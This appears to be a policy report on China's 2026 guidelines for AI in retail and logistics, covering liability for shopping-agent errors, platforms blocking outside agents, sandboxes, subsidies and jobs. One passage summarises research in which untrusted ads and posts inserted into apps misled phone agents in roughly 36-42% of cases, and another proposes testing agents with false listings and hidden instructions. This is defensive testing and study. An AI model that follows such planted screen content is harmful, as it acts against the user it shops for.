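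Livestream sellers must disclose throughout a broadcast that a presenter is AI-generated. Wenzhou Evening News (2026) explains in *AI数字人主播被“封杀”了，谁该担责？* that the merchant, the operator and the platform are responsible for what the presenter does. A merchant is therefore still responsible if the presenter promises a discount that doesn't exist.

Competition law covers some of the remaining conduct, but the amounts courts award vary widely. A software company used AI to write tens of thousands of articles about its rivals' products, with links to its own. A court in Wuxi found unfair competition and awarded one rival 3,000 yuan, according to CCTV's *利用AI批量生成软文“搭车”引流被判侵权* (2026). That amount is unlikely to deter a company that can generate another batch of articles overnight. A Guangzhou court ordered the seller of a device that taps phone screens to pay about 3 million yuan. Delivery riders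 had used it to grab orders faster than colleagues who tapped by hand, according to Yicai's *惩治利用AI引流等新型不正当竞争，最高法发典型案例* (2026). Sales of the device had totalled several million yuan, which gave the court a clearer measure of the seller's gain.

### When an agent buys the wrong item

For example, a shopper with a narrow balcony might ask an agent for a washing machine no wider than 60 cm and let it spend up to 2,000 yuan. The agent might then pay 1,890 yuan for one that is 62 cm wide.

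Software can't owe anyone money, so the claim has to be against a person or company. Under Article 48 of the E-Commerce Law, a contract made through an automated system binds whoever uses the system. The shopper is therefore the buyer, and can't treat the order as void simply because software placed it. But the article, passed in 2018, doesn't clearly settle what happens when an agent acts against its user's instructions. Under the Civil Code, people aren't bound by most contracts that a human representative made without authority, and lawyers can argue over whether this also applies to software.

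The quickest remedy is usually to send the machine back. If it is intact and the seven-day right applies, the seller has to refund the price, and the shopper normally pays for the return. If collection costs 150 yuan, the amount in dispute falls from 1,890 yuan to 150. The loss is larger if an installer has already connected the machine and the seller refuses to take it back. Few people would sue over a washing machine, but the shopper can also ask a court to cancel a contract made under a serious mistake, which can include one about specifications.

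| What went wrong | Who is most likely to pay | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|
| The seller listed the width as 60 cm | The seller, including the cost of return | Whether a false statement that only software could read deceives a consumer |
| The listing was correct, but the agent ignored the width | The agent's provider, if the shopper can prove fault | How much care the law expects of a provider |
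| The shopper approved a screen that clearly showed 62 cm | Mostly the shopper | Whether a quick tap proves informed approval |
| The agent spent 2,300 yuan despite the limit | The payment company or the agent's provider | Whether a payment made with stored permission is "unauthorised" |
| The platform knew the listing was false and left it up | The platform together with the seller | What the platform knew, or should have known |

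If the seller lied deliberately, the shopper could claim 5,670 yuan, three times the price, on top of the refund. The platform has to pay if it can't give the shopper the seller's real name, address and contact details. For the exceeded limit, the E-Commerce Law makes the payment company bear the loss from an unauthorised payment unless it proves the user was at fault. The company would probably argue that the shopper had authorised the agent, and that the agent's provider should have enforced the limit.

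The Supreme People's Court's opinions on AI disputes (2026), issued on 7 September, base liability on fault unless a law provides otherwise. Judges are to consider how the agent was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, what its maker could technically have done to prevent the harm, and how far the user could foresee and control it. A provider that used a language model for the width check instead of ordinary software would struggle to show that it had done what it could.

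A shopper would find a claim over a data leak easier to win than one over a wrong purchase by an AI agent. Under the personal information law, a company whose data handling causes harm has to prove that it was not at fault. For a wrong purchase, the shopper has to prove fault, and the best evidence is in the provider's log. If a party holds key electronic evidence and refuses without good reason to produce it, a court may draw an adverse inference against that party. A provider may try to exclude liability for all mistakes in its standard terms, but the Civil Code makes such terms invalid where they are unreasonable or cover gross negligence.

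The court's opinions also apply product liability to AI in a physical object, so a shopper whose agent came with their phone might argue that the phone was defective. The argument is weak if the agent bought a washing machine that is two centimetres too wide, because a defect in this sense means an unreasonable danger to people or property.

An agent's provider may also count as a trading platform, which would give it more duties. Guangdong's guidance on fair competition in online trade treats social networks and livestream services as platforms if they offer merchants product browsing, ordering and payment. An assistant that sells goods inside the chat looks similar, but one that navigates another company's online shop for the user is harder to classify.

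A dispute in Wenzhou suggests how judges may divide the loss when both sides are at fault. A merchant named Yuan paid 8,799 yuan for an avatar livestream service whose seller promised that the platform wouldn't ban it, but the platform banned it repeatedly. The court ordered the seller to return 6,000 yuan and made Yuan bear the remaining 2,799 yuan, because Yuan should have known that some platforms prohibited unattended broadcasts. A shopper who relies on a provider's promise that its agent "never overspends" would have a similar claim, but may recover less if they ignored a clear warning.

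### Apps that refuse outside agents

All of this assumes that the agent can access shopping apps. In December 2025 ByteDance, which owns the AI assistant Doubao, and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153, a phone with a test version of a Doubao assistant. According to 快科技, the assistant could search several shopping apps for the same product, compare prices, collect coupons and place an order, leaving payment to the user. It recognised text and buttons on the screen and imitated a person's taps, so it didn't need the apps to provide a technical connection. WeChat, Taobao, Alipay and several banking apps soon restricted it, and Doubao cut back some functions.

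The platforms' first security concern is that such an agent can see verification codes and private notifications. A bank may also be unable to reverse a mistaken transfer. In *Mobile GUI Agents under Real-world Threats*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested phone agents by adding material from untrusted third parties, such as advertisements and user posts, to apps. On average, the material misled the agents in 42.0% of cases across 122 live tasks and 36.1% across more than 3,000 fixed screens. The researchers had altered the screens, so these rates don't show how often ordinary purchases would go wrong. But shopping apps contain a lot of third-party text, and every agent tested did markedly worse when such material was added.

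Platforms want "dual authorisation", meaning permission from both the user and the app. A 2026 report in the series *中国智能体市场洞察系列* proposes that agents use an app's own interface where one exists, and read the screen only for unusual tasks, with stricter checks. An interface can, for example, limit an agent to searching and filling a basket, and keep a record of both. A seller's description can still mislead the agent, but the interface limits what the agent can do afterwards.

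For agent makers, the issue is who controls the shopper's choice. Shopping apps earn money from advertising and search rankings, which lose value when an agent reads the results on the shopper's behalf. *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入* describes this commercial motive for refusing agents alongside the security concerns. ByteDance, which makes the Doubao agent, has commercial interests too. It runs its own shopping and advertising businesses, so rivals that accepted its agent would be giving a competitor access to their apps. Some experts argued in September that an agent working through the screen needs only the user's permission, according to NetEase's *专家热议智能体治理边界* (2026).

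A regulator could separate the two motives by looking at how an app treats its own agent. If Taobao lets Alibaba's assistant place orders under certain safeguards, it can offer the same terms to an outside agent that meets them, and it would need a further reason to refuse. According to 서, the April 2026 measures on e-commerce include a pledge to curb platforms' abuse of a dominant position, but a complainant would first have to show that the platform was dominant.

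#### Rulings in Guangzhou and California

The first important Chinese order favoured the platforms. On 30 April 2026 the Guangzhou Internet Court issued an injunction against the developer of an open-source agent that operated another company's app through a phone's accessibility service, which is designed for people with disabilities. The court ordered the developer to stop offering downloads, stop bypassing the app's protections, and delete its tutorials and the data, according to TMTPost's *智能体第一案，判了什么* (2026). It did not accept that the agent's open-source, non-profit status excused the developer. MLex's *China court orders halt to AI agent in landmark unfair competition case* (2026) describes the order as a measure to preserve the status quo in an unfair competition case. The order therefore carries less authority than a final judgment, and it doesn't decide whether platforms ever have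 to admit an agent that behaves safely.

On 4 August, an American appeal court took a different view of a similar dispute. It lifted an injunction that Amazon had won in March against Perplexity, whose Comet browser shopped through customers' accounts. The order had never taken effect while Perplexity appealed. The court found that Amazon was unlikely to win under the computer access laws. Comet sent screen information from the user's device to Perplexity, which sent instructions back, so the court considered that the user had accessed Amazon, using the agent as a tool. Amazon can still rely on its terms of service and other claims, according to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026). The ruling has no force in China, and the two courts applied different kinds of law, but it shows that the outcome can depend on technical design. Perplexity might have lost if the agent had run on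 its own servers.

#### Refusals and agreements since September

Doubao released a consumer version on 14 September 2026 with a protocol that let apps refuse automation. For 30 days, it would in principle operate only apps that had agreed. It would then gradually expand to apps that had not refused, based on their level of risk. Developers could also forbid particular actions, such as posting, deleting or reading sensitive pages.

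The changed default makes apps responsible for refusing agent access. A small developer that never saw the notice might find an agent operating its app, while Tencent was unlikely to miss it. By 14 October, 155 apps had refused, 66 of them linked to Tencent and 23 to Alibaba. A week later the list had grown to 166, and Doubao had itself restricted its assistant on banking, payment and lending apps, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *豆包手机助手主动限制AI对金融类应用的操作能力* (2026). The security case looks strongest for financial apps, since Doubao restricted its assistant there voluntarily.

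Blocking can also affect users who aren't using an agent. In September, players on the new NaviX Ultra phone lost access to the Tencent game Honor of Kings. A reporter was banned for one minute even though the phone's screen-operating function was switched off, according to 世界新聞網's *搭載豆包手機助手 NaviX Ultra玩「王者榮耀」遭無預警封號 官方致歉*. Tencent was still investigating, and the ban may have been a detection error.

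Negotiated access has made more progress. In June WeChat began letting developers connect mini-programs, the small apps inside WeChat, to its AI. The first test group included JD.com, Meituan and Ctrip, and Tencent is working with phone makers such as Honor on links between agents, according to 聯合新聞網's *不願讓AI操作 豆包手機遭逾百款App拒絕*. The AI company StepFun has agreements with nearly 100 businesses, including Alipay and Ctrip, for an agent that books tickets, travel and local services. In 聯合新聞網's *陸AI代理熱…引爆平台生態戰 App廣告曝光、支付入口等恐被「架空」*, industry insiders expect apps to let agents do ordinary tasks such as ordering taxis and takeaways, but to keep payments and private contacts largely closed.

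That would give shoppers useful agents with fewer security risks. But a start-up that has to negotiate with 100 companies needs lawyers and bargaining power. App operators could also accept agents that send them customers and exclude those that compare their prices. Common access conditions, and a requirement that operators give reasons for every refusal, would reduce both problems.

### How a trusted data space works

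Agents and factories also need data that companies are reluctant to hand over. Suppose a washing machine maker wants to know why shoppers return its machines, and three retailers have the answers. In a trusted data space, they could proceed as follows:

1. The operator checks each company's identity, and the companies agree who may use which data, for what purpose and for how long.
2. Each retailer keeps its customer records on its own system and describes them in a shared catalogue.
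3. The maker sends a permitted question, such as how many buyers of each model gave size as the reason for a return.
4. Software runs the question on the retailers' records and releases only totals, and it refuses any group smaller than, say, 20 buyers.
5. The system logs the question and the answer, so that an auditor can check both.

The maker learns, without receiving a list of names and addresses, that one model is too deep for many balconies. The minimum group size is not enough protection by itself. If the maker asks about 20 buyers and then about the same 20 plus one more, it can subtract the first answer from the second and learn about the extra person, so the software has to check combinations of questions. The software can't correct a retailer's mistakes, such as recording every return as "changed mind".

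China's National Data Administration plans to have more than 100 trusted data spaces by 2028. The closest retail example with published results is the data platform of the Digital Life centre, one of the Ministry of Commerce's nine technology centres. Beijing News reports that the centre analyses demand using data from more than 2,000 shops nationwide, and that this has led brands to develop more than 650 new products. Meng Yue of the Ministry described the platform as an information platform and gave no details of technical limits on data use, so the example is better evidence of the commercial value of pooled data than of the safeguards. The product count does not show how many of the products sold or how many the brands would have launched anyway.

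### How a sandbox works

In a sandbox, a company tries a new product on real customers within limits set by a regulator. The two agree on the number of users, the maximum loss, the duration and the events that would stop the trial. The company has to tell customers that they are taking part and how it will compensate them. At the end, the regulator can approve wider use, extend the trial or close it. Beijing's staged road tests for driverless vans work in much the same way.

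The People's Bank of China has run sandboxes for financial technology since December 2019. Beijing's first group had six projects. In one, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China attached electronic tags to goods, tracked them from production to sale and recorded the data on a blockchain. Shoppers could check where an item came from, and the bank could use the records when lending to suppliers. Companies had to publish a description of each project, accept complaints from the public and prepare an exit plan. They still had to obey existing financial law.

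The central bank extended the scheme to other cities, and some projects completed their trials and moved into ordinary use. This is good evidence that Chinese regulators can run such trials, but completing a trial does not prove that customers benefited. To show that they did, the regulator would have to publish losses, complaints and a comparison with customers outside the trial.

A commercial agent would need a fairly large trial. Even if it made 1,000 purchases without a serious mistake, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 serious mistakes a day at a million daily purchases. The regulator could raise the limit on purchases in stages, perhaps from 1,000 to 100,000. It could also have testers use false listings and hidden instructions, since an agent might otherwise pass only because no one had tried to cheat it.

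### Whether to permit first or regulate first

Guo Weihua's call for sandboxes is on the permissive side of this debate. Fang Yu, of a data governance committee at the Internet Society of China, also favors a permissive approach. Fang wants regulators to begin with guidance, model cases and industry codes, and to pass fixed rules only after the industry broadly agrees, according to Science and Technology Daily's *美国法院撤销智能体访问禁令 或为代理式AI创新松绑* (2026). Fang also warns against giving developers more liability than necessary. The speed at which the technology changes supports this view. A detailed rule written in December 2025 might have covered only agents that tap the screen, just before companies began to negotiate direct connections.

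Wang Xianqing, a vice-president of the China Society of Commercial Economy, puts standards first, with safety as a backstop. Wang wants clear limits on business data and a working system of risk warnings, according to Economic Daily. One argument for putting standards first is that companies set their own rules in the meantime. Large platforms do this by blocking agents, and agent makers do it by deciding how to treat apps that don't say whether they allow agents. Shoppers and small developers have little say in either decision. Waiting for "broad industry agreement" may also mean never acting, since companies with opposing interests may never agree.

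Fixed rules also have drawbacks. If every shopping agent needed registration and outside testing, Alibaba could spread the expense over millions of users, while a small company might give up on offering one. A strict rule on payments could apply even to an agent that only compares prices.

The choice becomes easier if regulators separate duties that hardly depend on the technology from those that do. Spending limits, clear confirmation screens and purchase logs available to the user make sense whether the agent uses a screen or an interface, and they would supply much of the evidence missing from the washing machine dispute. Regulators could make these binding now and use sandboxes for questions that need evidence, such as how large a purchase an agent may make without confirmation. Regulators don't yet know which technical method of giving agents access to apps is safest, but they could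 already require a platform to explain why it refuses access and to apply the same safety conditions to its own agent.

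## Money, small businesses and jobs

Agents and robots cost money, as do the purchase logs, tests and spending limits that apply to them, and most of the businesses the guidelines are meant to help are tiny. Economic Daily reported that China's fifth economic census counted nearly 56 million self-employed businesses in wholesale, retail, accommodation and catering. Measure 18 relies on existing funding channels but names none, so a shop owner has to find out which programmes apply.

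### Existing sources of money

| Channel | Size | Who can use it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-in programme | 250 billion yuan in 2026 | People buying eligible cars, appliances and electronics | Central government has distributed the whole year's money |
| Interest subsidy on consumer loans | 1 percentage point, up to 5,000 yuan a year per borrower at each lender | People borrowing to buy goods or services | Runs to 31 December |
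| Interest subsidy for service businesses | 1 point for up to a year, on loans of up to 20 million yuan | Eleven fields, including retail and catering | Runs to 31 December |
| Interest subsidy for small private firms | 1 point on working capital or 1.5 on fixed assets, for up to two years, on loans of up to 75 million yuan | Eligible small and medium-sized private firms | Covers working capital since 1 August |
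| Special guarantee plan | 500 billion yuan over two years | Eligible small and medium-sized firms | Began in 2026 |
| Central bank relending for services and elderly care | 500 billion yuan | Banks | In use |
| Local computing vouchers | Set by each city | Mainly companies that develop AI | Varies by city |

Shops sold 2.61 trillion yuan of goods under the trade-in programme in 2025. Sales for 2026 had passed 2 trillion yuan by 28 October, according to IT之家's *商务部：2026 年以来消费品以旧换新带动销售额超 2 万亿元，惠及超 2.5 亿人次* (2026). These totals count the full price of each car, fridge or phone, and the state pays at most about an eighth of that.

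Funding for the trade-in programme fell from 300 billion yuan in 2025 to 250 billion in 2026, and the programme now covers six types of appliance instead of 12, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸家電以舊換新銷量年減約20% 數位產品增37%* (2026). In the first nine months, subsidised appliance sales fell by about 20%, while sales of phones and other digital products rose by about 37%. The programme added smart glasses this year. Buyers get 15% off, up to 1,500 yuan on an appliance and up to 500 yuan on a digital product that costs no more than 6,000 yuan, according to IT之家's *2026 年国庆假期有关部门将发放超 3.1 亿元消费券，叠加地方配套补贴激活市场活力* (2026). The subsidies may bring customers to phone shops, but they don't help small restaurants.

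The subsidy on consumer loans is much smaller for most people. Someone who borrows 3,000 yuan for a year to buy a washing machine saves at most 30 yuan. A person would have to borrow 500,000 yuan for a year to reach the limit of 5,000 yuan. The limit was 3,000 yuan until August, and the scheme now covers all kinds of credit card instalments, according to the China Securities Journal report *银行落实贷款贴息新政 财政资金激活消费与实体经济* (2026).

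#### Loans for businesses

The interest subsidy for service businesses that ministries announced in August 2025 covered eight fields and loans of up to 1 million yuan per business, according to 新华社 (2025). In January the Finance Ministry and three other bodies added retail, digital services and green services, and raised the limit to 10 million yuan, in *关于优化实施服务业经营主体贷款贴息政策的通知* (2026). The limit has since doubled to 20 million yuan. The higher limits help a hotel that wants to borrow 15 million yuan, but make no difference to a grocer who borrows 100,000 yuan, because that loan was already well below the first limit.

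Eligibility also depends on how officials classify a business. Wholesalers aren't on the list, although they are asked to digitise under measure 8. Courier and loading firms qualify only if they meet the standards for green logistics. A borrower who falls behind on repayments loses the subsidy, and banks must ensure that no loan receives two central subsidies.

New business loans had an average interest rate of about 3.0% in June, according to 中国人民银行's *中国货币政策执行报告 2026年第二季度* (2026), so a subsidy of one percentage point removes about a third of the interest. The increase in lenders in the two business schemes, from about 100 to about 400 in August, may be more useful to small towns, since many of the new lenders are local and rural banks.

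Some shops can't borrow because they have no property to pledge. The guarantee plan may help them, since a public guarantee fund repays part of the loan if the borrower can't, though the borrower still owes the money. HK01's *財政部及人行等發通知 延個人消費貸款財政貼息至今年底* (2026) reports that the plan covers loans for shop fittings and working capital.

Through relending, the People's Bank of China lends at low rates to commercial banks, which choose which businesses to lend to and bear the losses. Shops can't apply for relending directly, but they may benefit from it without knowing it exists. The central bank created a relending facility for services and elderly care in 2025, according to its report for the fourth quarter of that year. In January 2026 it added 1 trillion yuan of relending for private firms, at 1.25% for one year, and banks had drawn about 800 billion yuan of that by the end of July.

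#### How much the loan subsidies achieve

The central government set aside 100 billion yuan in 2026 for six policies, including the interest subsidies and the guarantee plan. *财政贴息三项优化落地* (高政扬, 2026), a commentary for the financial news outlet Yicai, credits them with "levering" more than 20 trillion yuan of new loans from January to July. But that total was only 4.5%, or roughly 0.9 trillion yuan, higher than a year earlier. Even if the policies caused all of that growth, banks would have made most of the loans anyway.

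Demand for credit is weak. Outstanding yuan loans shrank by 340 billion yuan in July, the worst month on record, according to Yicai's *财政贴息大升级！六大行集体公告明确政策细节* (亓宁, 2026). An industry veteran told Yicai that some creditworthy borrowers may no longer want loans, and that loans to weaker borrowers could easily turn bad. Cheaper loans are therefore of limited use to a shop that is short of customers.

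#### Computing support

Measure 14 extends an existing plan for small AI companies and aims to give AI start-ups in commerce affordable computing power. Training a model can take weeks on rented chips, and some cities pay part of the bill with vouchers. In December 2024, Shenzhen announced up to 500 million yuan a year in vouchers, which covered up to half of a company's computing contract, or 60% for a start-up. Terms change, so applicants need the city's current notice.

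An ordinary grocer doesn't train models and would gain only if a supplier passed on the saving. According to Economic Daily, measure 16 offers small firms more direct help by having the Ministry of Commerce's technology centres share proven digital tools with them. The measure also supports smart warehousing and digital supply chain companies applying for official status as specialised, innovative small firms (专精特新). The guidelines give neither prices for the shared tools nor the number of shops that should receive them.

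### What one small shop could gain

Suppose a couple run a neighbourhood grocery that sells 500,000 yuan of goods a year. After paying suppliers, they keep 20%, or 100,000 yuan, to cover rent and their own income. They are considering a tablet-based AI system that forecasts orders, writes product descriptions and answers messages. These figures and those in the table are assumptions.

| Item | Cost per year |
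|---|---|
| Software subscription | 3,000 yuan |
| Tablet costing 2,000 yuan, used for four years | 500 yuan |
| One hour a week to check the system's work, at 25 yuan an hour | 1,300 yuan |
| Total | 4,800 yuan |

The shop could recover this cost through 24,000 yuan of extra sales, a rise of 4.8%. It could also recover it by reducing food waste. If 2% of its stock spoils, the couple lose 8,000 yuan a year, and the system would have to prevent 60% of that loss. If the system only saved time, it would have to free about 3.7 hours a week, and the couple would have to use them for something worth 25 yuan an hour. A combination of smaller gains could also be enough.

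This shop looks less likely to increase its sales with a chatbot. In the experiments by Fang and colleagues, a chatbot raised sales by 16.3% among customers who would otherwise have received only an automatic message. To add 24,000 yuan in sales at that rate, the grocery would already need to sell about 147,000 yuan, or 29% of its total, to people whose online questions it now leaves unanswered. Few corner groceries would meet that condition, though an online clothes shop might.

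The price may also be higher. The Wenzhou merchant who sued over a banned avatar livestream had paid 8,799 yuan for the service. If the grocery paid that much for a year's software, its total cost would be 10,599 yuan and it would need a 10.6% rise in sales.

Subsidies hardly change the result. If one of the couple bought the tablet as a private customer, the trade-in programme could take 300 yuan off the price. A subsidised one-year loan of 5,000 yuan for the tablet and software would save up to 50 yuan more. Together that is 7% of the first year's spending on equipment and software. The couple would do better to ask for a free trial month and record how much food they throw away and how long they spend on orders, both before and during the trial.

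Paying a subscription of 3,000 yuan a year for each of the 56 million businesses would cost 168 billion yuan annually, more than the central budget for all six loan and guarantee policies. By August those policies had reached 6.22 million firms, which would be only about 11% of the 56 million even if all were self-employed traders in these fields. Wang Xianqing, of the China Society of Commercial Economy, told Economic Daily that the main task now is to get help to merchants who don't know about it. A city could start with a page listing each subsidy, its closing date and the bank that handles it.

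### Who works in these trades

The economic census counted about 88 million self-employed businesses across all fields, in which almost 180 million people worked, or about two per business. At that average, the 56 million in commerce and catering would provide work for some 114 million people, not including company employees. Many of these people are owners and their relatives. If a supermarket with better software takes their customers, they may work the same hours for less money, and their lost income would not be recorded as a dismissal.

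Delivery depends heavily on people without ordinary employment contracts. China had 84 million workers in new forms of employment, according to a national survey published by its trade union federation in 2023. The category includes couriers, food delivery riders and drivers who find work through apps.

The measures could take over parts of these jobs more easily than whole ones.

| Worker | Tasks that AI or machines could take over | Tasks that mostly remain |
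|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant | Product advice, stock counts, reordering | Filling shelves, solving complaints, helping people who want a person |
| Online sales staff | Routine questions, product descriptions, overnight livestreams | Refund disputes, checking what the AI promises |
| Warehouse worker | Storing and fetching boxes, sorting parcels | Picking awkward items, packing, clearing faults |
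| Van driver | Regular trips from depot to pick-up station | Difficult routes, rescuing stuck vans |
| Courier | Fetching parcels from the depot | Most deliveries to the door |

A shop that automates a third of an assistant's tasks may keep the assistant and improve its service. But if it does this for three assistants, it could give the remaining work to two of them.

### What studies find for China

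In the most specific Chinese result, companies more exposed to AI advertised a larger share of jobs for flexible workers, whom companies hire instead of full-time employees. *人工智能、人力资本结构与灵活用工*, by 刘行, 张昊天 and 田轩, used language-processing software to identify these jobs in online adverts from 2014 to 2024. A rise in AI exposure of one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies, raised the flexible share of advertised jobs by 1.13 percentage points, or about 11 more flexible jobs in a company that advertises 1,000.

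The researchers attribute this to AI making some tasks simpler and more uniform, so that flexible workers need fewer skills to do them. Exposed companies advertised fewer full-time jobs and more flexible ones for people with less education, lower pay and less experience. A warehouse that might once have trained a full-time clerk to remember where everything was can instead hire someone for the busiest four hours and give them a screen that shows the shelf number. The study also found that flexible hiring lowered labour costs and raised operating margins.

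The effect remained after checks for other explanations. But job adverts reflect hiring plans rather than total employment, and a company can be exposed to AI without using it. The data also end before the shopping agents and large van fleets of 2026. The result is good evidence that insecure work can grow before total employment falls, but weak evidence of how many shop jobs will disappear.

Other Chinese research raises concerns about jobs and incomes but doesn't establish how large the effects will be. In *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业*, the economist Cai Fang (蔡昉, 2025) warns that new jobs may be fewer than those lost and may come later. Cai argues that the balance depends on what developers and governments want AI to do, and that companies can raise productivity without cutting staff. In *人工智能技术对我国就业及收入的影响分析*, 卢艳 and 桂林翠 (2025) expect vulnerable workers to have more trouble finding jobs, and think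 income gaps will very probably widen.

*人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, a review by 李力行 and 王安琪 (2026), explains why forecasts differ so much. AI's effect depends on whether companies adopt it, which tasks it replaces or assists, what skills workers have and how companies reorganise, according to the review. It calls for better measurement of adoption in China, and for research on flexible workers and young people in junior jobs. Both groups matter a great deal in retail and delivery, where many people find their first job.

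### Training and new occupations

Measure 17 encourages colleges and companies to build shared training centres. It also promotes "order-based" courses, in which a company helps design the teaching and agrees to hire people who finish. This training suits a student who wants to repair warehouse robots, but a 48-year-old van driver with a family may be unable to spend two years at college. The measure contains nothing specific about workers who lose their jobs.

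The guidelines also propose new occupations in logistics robotics and the management of intelligent systems. When the state recognises an occupation, training centres can teach to a common standard and workers can earn a certificate that employers understand, but recognition doesn't create vacancies. Officials can judge a course by how many participants have a related job six months later, what they earn, and how many of them came from the trades the machines affected.

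The General Office of the State Council dealt with displaced workers more directly in another document published that month, its guidelines on AI and employment. These were dated 16 October 2026 and published a week later, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業*. They contain 18 tasks in six areas: creating jobs, adopting AI in ways that protect employment, training, employment services, workers' rights and social security, and monitoring risks. The guidelines on retail, logistics and services also contain 18 measures, but they have a different aim.

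| Subject | Guidelines on technology-driven commerce | Guidelines on AI and employment |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of automation | Spread automated warehouses, driverless delivery and commercial robots | Be cautious in labour-intensive industries; start with dangerous jobs and those short of workers |
| Workers who may lose their jobs | No specific measure | Encourage companies to give notice and help with retraining or new posts |
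| Training | Courses and centres run with commercial companies | AI training for graduates, young people, migrant workers and the unemployed |
| New occupations | Logistics robots, intelligent systems | Digital managers, AI engineers and AI trainers |
| Checking the effects | Collect successful examples | Survey AI's effects on jobs; set up research centres |

A logistics company that wants to follow both documents should therefore first automate work it can't find staff for, such as night shifts or heavy lifting. The employment guidelines call the period of notice and support an "unemployment buffer period" (失业缓冲期). According to IT之家's extracts, the guidelines only encourage companies to explore it. The extracts give no minimum length.

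Rai (2026) reports in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* that officials should assess an AI project's effect on jobs if the effect could be large and companies need permission to enter that market. A driverless delivery service that needs a permit might fall under this rule, but a supermarket chatbot probably wouldn't.

The Labour Contract Law gives employees firmer protection than app-based couriers have. A company that plans to lay off at least 20 people, or a tenth of its staff, must explain the plan to the union or all employees 30 days in advance and report it to the labour authorities. A courier who works through an app often has no employment contract and can lose work without being laid off. The employment guidelines promise better social security for flexible workers, which matters especially if AI moves more people into such work.

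### Will AI create or remove work?

Chinese officials expect AI to both replace and create jobs, but they emphasise new work. The employment guidelines promote AI start-ups and new services, and encourage central and western regions to take on device manufacturing and data labelling, which means marking up pictures, text or recordings so that models can learn from them, according to 經濟通. Workers' Daily, the trade union federation's newspaper, went further in January and called the fear of replacement a misreading, HK01's *人社部：將出台應對人工智能影響促就業文件* reports. The newspaper cited nurses who had become service robot operators.

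The newspaper also cited a World Economic Forum forecast that 170 million jobs would appear worldwide by 2030 and 92 million would disappear, a net gain of 78 million. Because that forecast is global and includes many causes besides AI, such as population change and the shift to clean energy, it can't show that China's shops and depots will gain jobs. The nurses are a better example of how one job can turn into another, but there are too few of them to show how often that happens.

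A sound economic argument supports the official position. If automation makes delivery cheaper, people may order more, and companies then need more loaders, mechanics and couriers for the last few metres. AI could also help a small shop survive and keep its staff. The State Council's *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), its five-year employment plan, relies on services to provide more jobs.

The argument for job losses is strongest where companies buy machines to save on wages. On a regular parcel route, most of the saving from a driverless van comes from the driver's pay. If one supervisor watches ten vans that each used to need a driver, nine jobs disappear, less any extra work in loading and repairs. Traffic on those routes would have to grow tenfold to keep ten people employed as supervisors. Cheaper delivery might raise orders by a fifth or even double them, but a tenfold rise is very unlikely.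 Van drivers on simple routes therefore have good reason to worry, even if total delivery employment keeps growing.

The jobs of couriers who deliver to the door are safer for now because the driverless vans stop at a station. Shop jobs fall between these and the most exposed jobs, because an AI agent can answer questions at no extra cost per customer, but a person still has to unpack the stock.

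National unemployment figures can't show whether AI is displacing workers. The urban rate was 5.2% in September, while the rate for people aged 16 to 24 who were not studying was 18%, up 0.3 percentage points from a year earlier. A weak economy alone could explain that rise. There are also still too few driverless vans to have a visible effect on national data. If each of the roughly 30,000 in service at the end of 2025 had replaced one driver, the jobs lost would have equalled less than 0.04% of the 84 million people in new forms of employment.

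Comparing cities would be more informative. Cities opened their roads to driverless vans at different times, so researchers could compare drivers' hours, hourly pay and contracts in early and late cities, before and after the vans arrived. They would have to check that the early cities weren't already growing faster. They should also follow the same workers for at least a year, because a count of jobs would miss a driver who moved from a full-time post to a few shifts a week. The survey planned under the employment guidelines could collect these data if it includes app-based and self-employed workers as well as company employees.

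## How to tell whether the guidelines are working

A city could carry out all 18 measures without raising consumption. For example, it might open a shop with an AI sales adviser, and customers might spend there what they would otherwise have spent next door. An evaluation therefore needs to check whether officials carried out the measures, whether businesses kept using the technology, and whether people then bought more or goods reached them more cheaply.

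### Indicators and baselines

The guidelines set no indicators, so those below are proposals. The baselines are the latest figures available in early December 2026.

| Question | Indicator | Where to find it | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did officials carry out the measures? | Local plans that name a responsible office, a budget and a deadline | Provincial and city governments | None in news coverage |
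| Did officials carry out the measures? | Publication of promised documents, such as the robot standards guide | Ministries' websites | Promised in October, for 2026 |
| Did firms adopt the technology? | Share of larger industrial firms using AI | Industry ministry | More than 30%, with no stated minimum level of use |
| Did firms adopt the technology? | Share of small shops still using an AI tool after six months | A city survey | None, so the city needs to survey shops before it spends money |
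| Did firms adopt the technology? | Orders per driverless van per day | Operators' reports to the city | Four or five in Qingdao, on an insider's estimate |
| Did consumption rise? | Retail sales of goods and services combined | National Bureau of Statistics | Up 2.5% in January–October |
| Did consumption rise? | Household spending per person, after inflation | National Bureau of Statistics | Up 2.7% in January–September |
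| Did efficiency improve? | Logistics costs as a share of GDP | China Federation of Logistics and Purchasing | 13.8% in January–September |
| Did efficiency improve? | Unsold stock as a share of sales | Company accounts or a city survey | None for small firms |

Combined retail sales of goods and services are a better test than retail sales of consumer goods alone. If a family buys ten visits from a cleaner instead of a new vacuum cleaner, retail sales of consumer goods fall even though the family spends just as much. On the day the guidelines came out, *China's retail sales of goods, services up 2.6% in first three quarters* (闫, 2026) reported that combined sales had grown by 2.6% from January to September. Growth for the first ten months was slightly lower, at 2.5%, according to Xinhua's *China's retail sales of goods, services up 2.5 pct* (2026). Household spending per person, for which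 Limen China's *“A New Economic Growth Model for China” Unsolicited Advice for China* (2026) gives a figure of 2.7%, is a useful cross-check.

The logistics ratio fell by 0.2 percentage points from a year earlier, according to Global Times' *China's logistics sees improved performance as industrial upgrades support growth* (2026). With total logistics costs of 14.8 trillion yuan, this fall is worth a little over 200 billion yuan. But the ratio can fall without any gain in efficiency. Suppose an economy produces 100 yuan of output and spends 14 yuan on logistics. If it adds 2 yuan of haircuts and cinema tickets, which need almost no transport, the ratio drops to 13.7% even though moving goods is no more efficient. Services are growing faster than goods in China, which may explain some of the recent fall.

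Delivery prices can also mislead evaluators, because they depend on pricing policy as well as automation. Average revenue per parcel rose 2.7% to about 7.69 yuan in the first ten months of 2026, as policies against price wars took effect, according to Global Times' *China's logistics sector revenue rises 4.2% to 12.3 trillion yuan* (2026). An evaluator might conclude from this that automation had failed, even if courier companies' own costs were falling. The cost per parcel in those companies' accounts is a better measure of what vans and sorting machines achieve.

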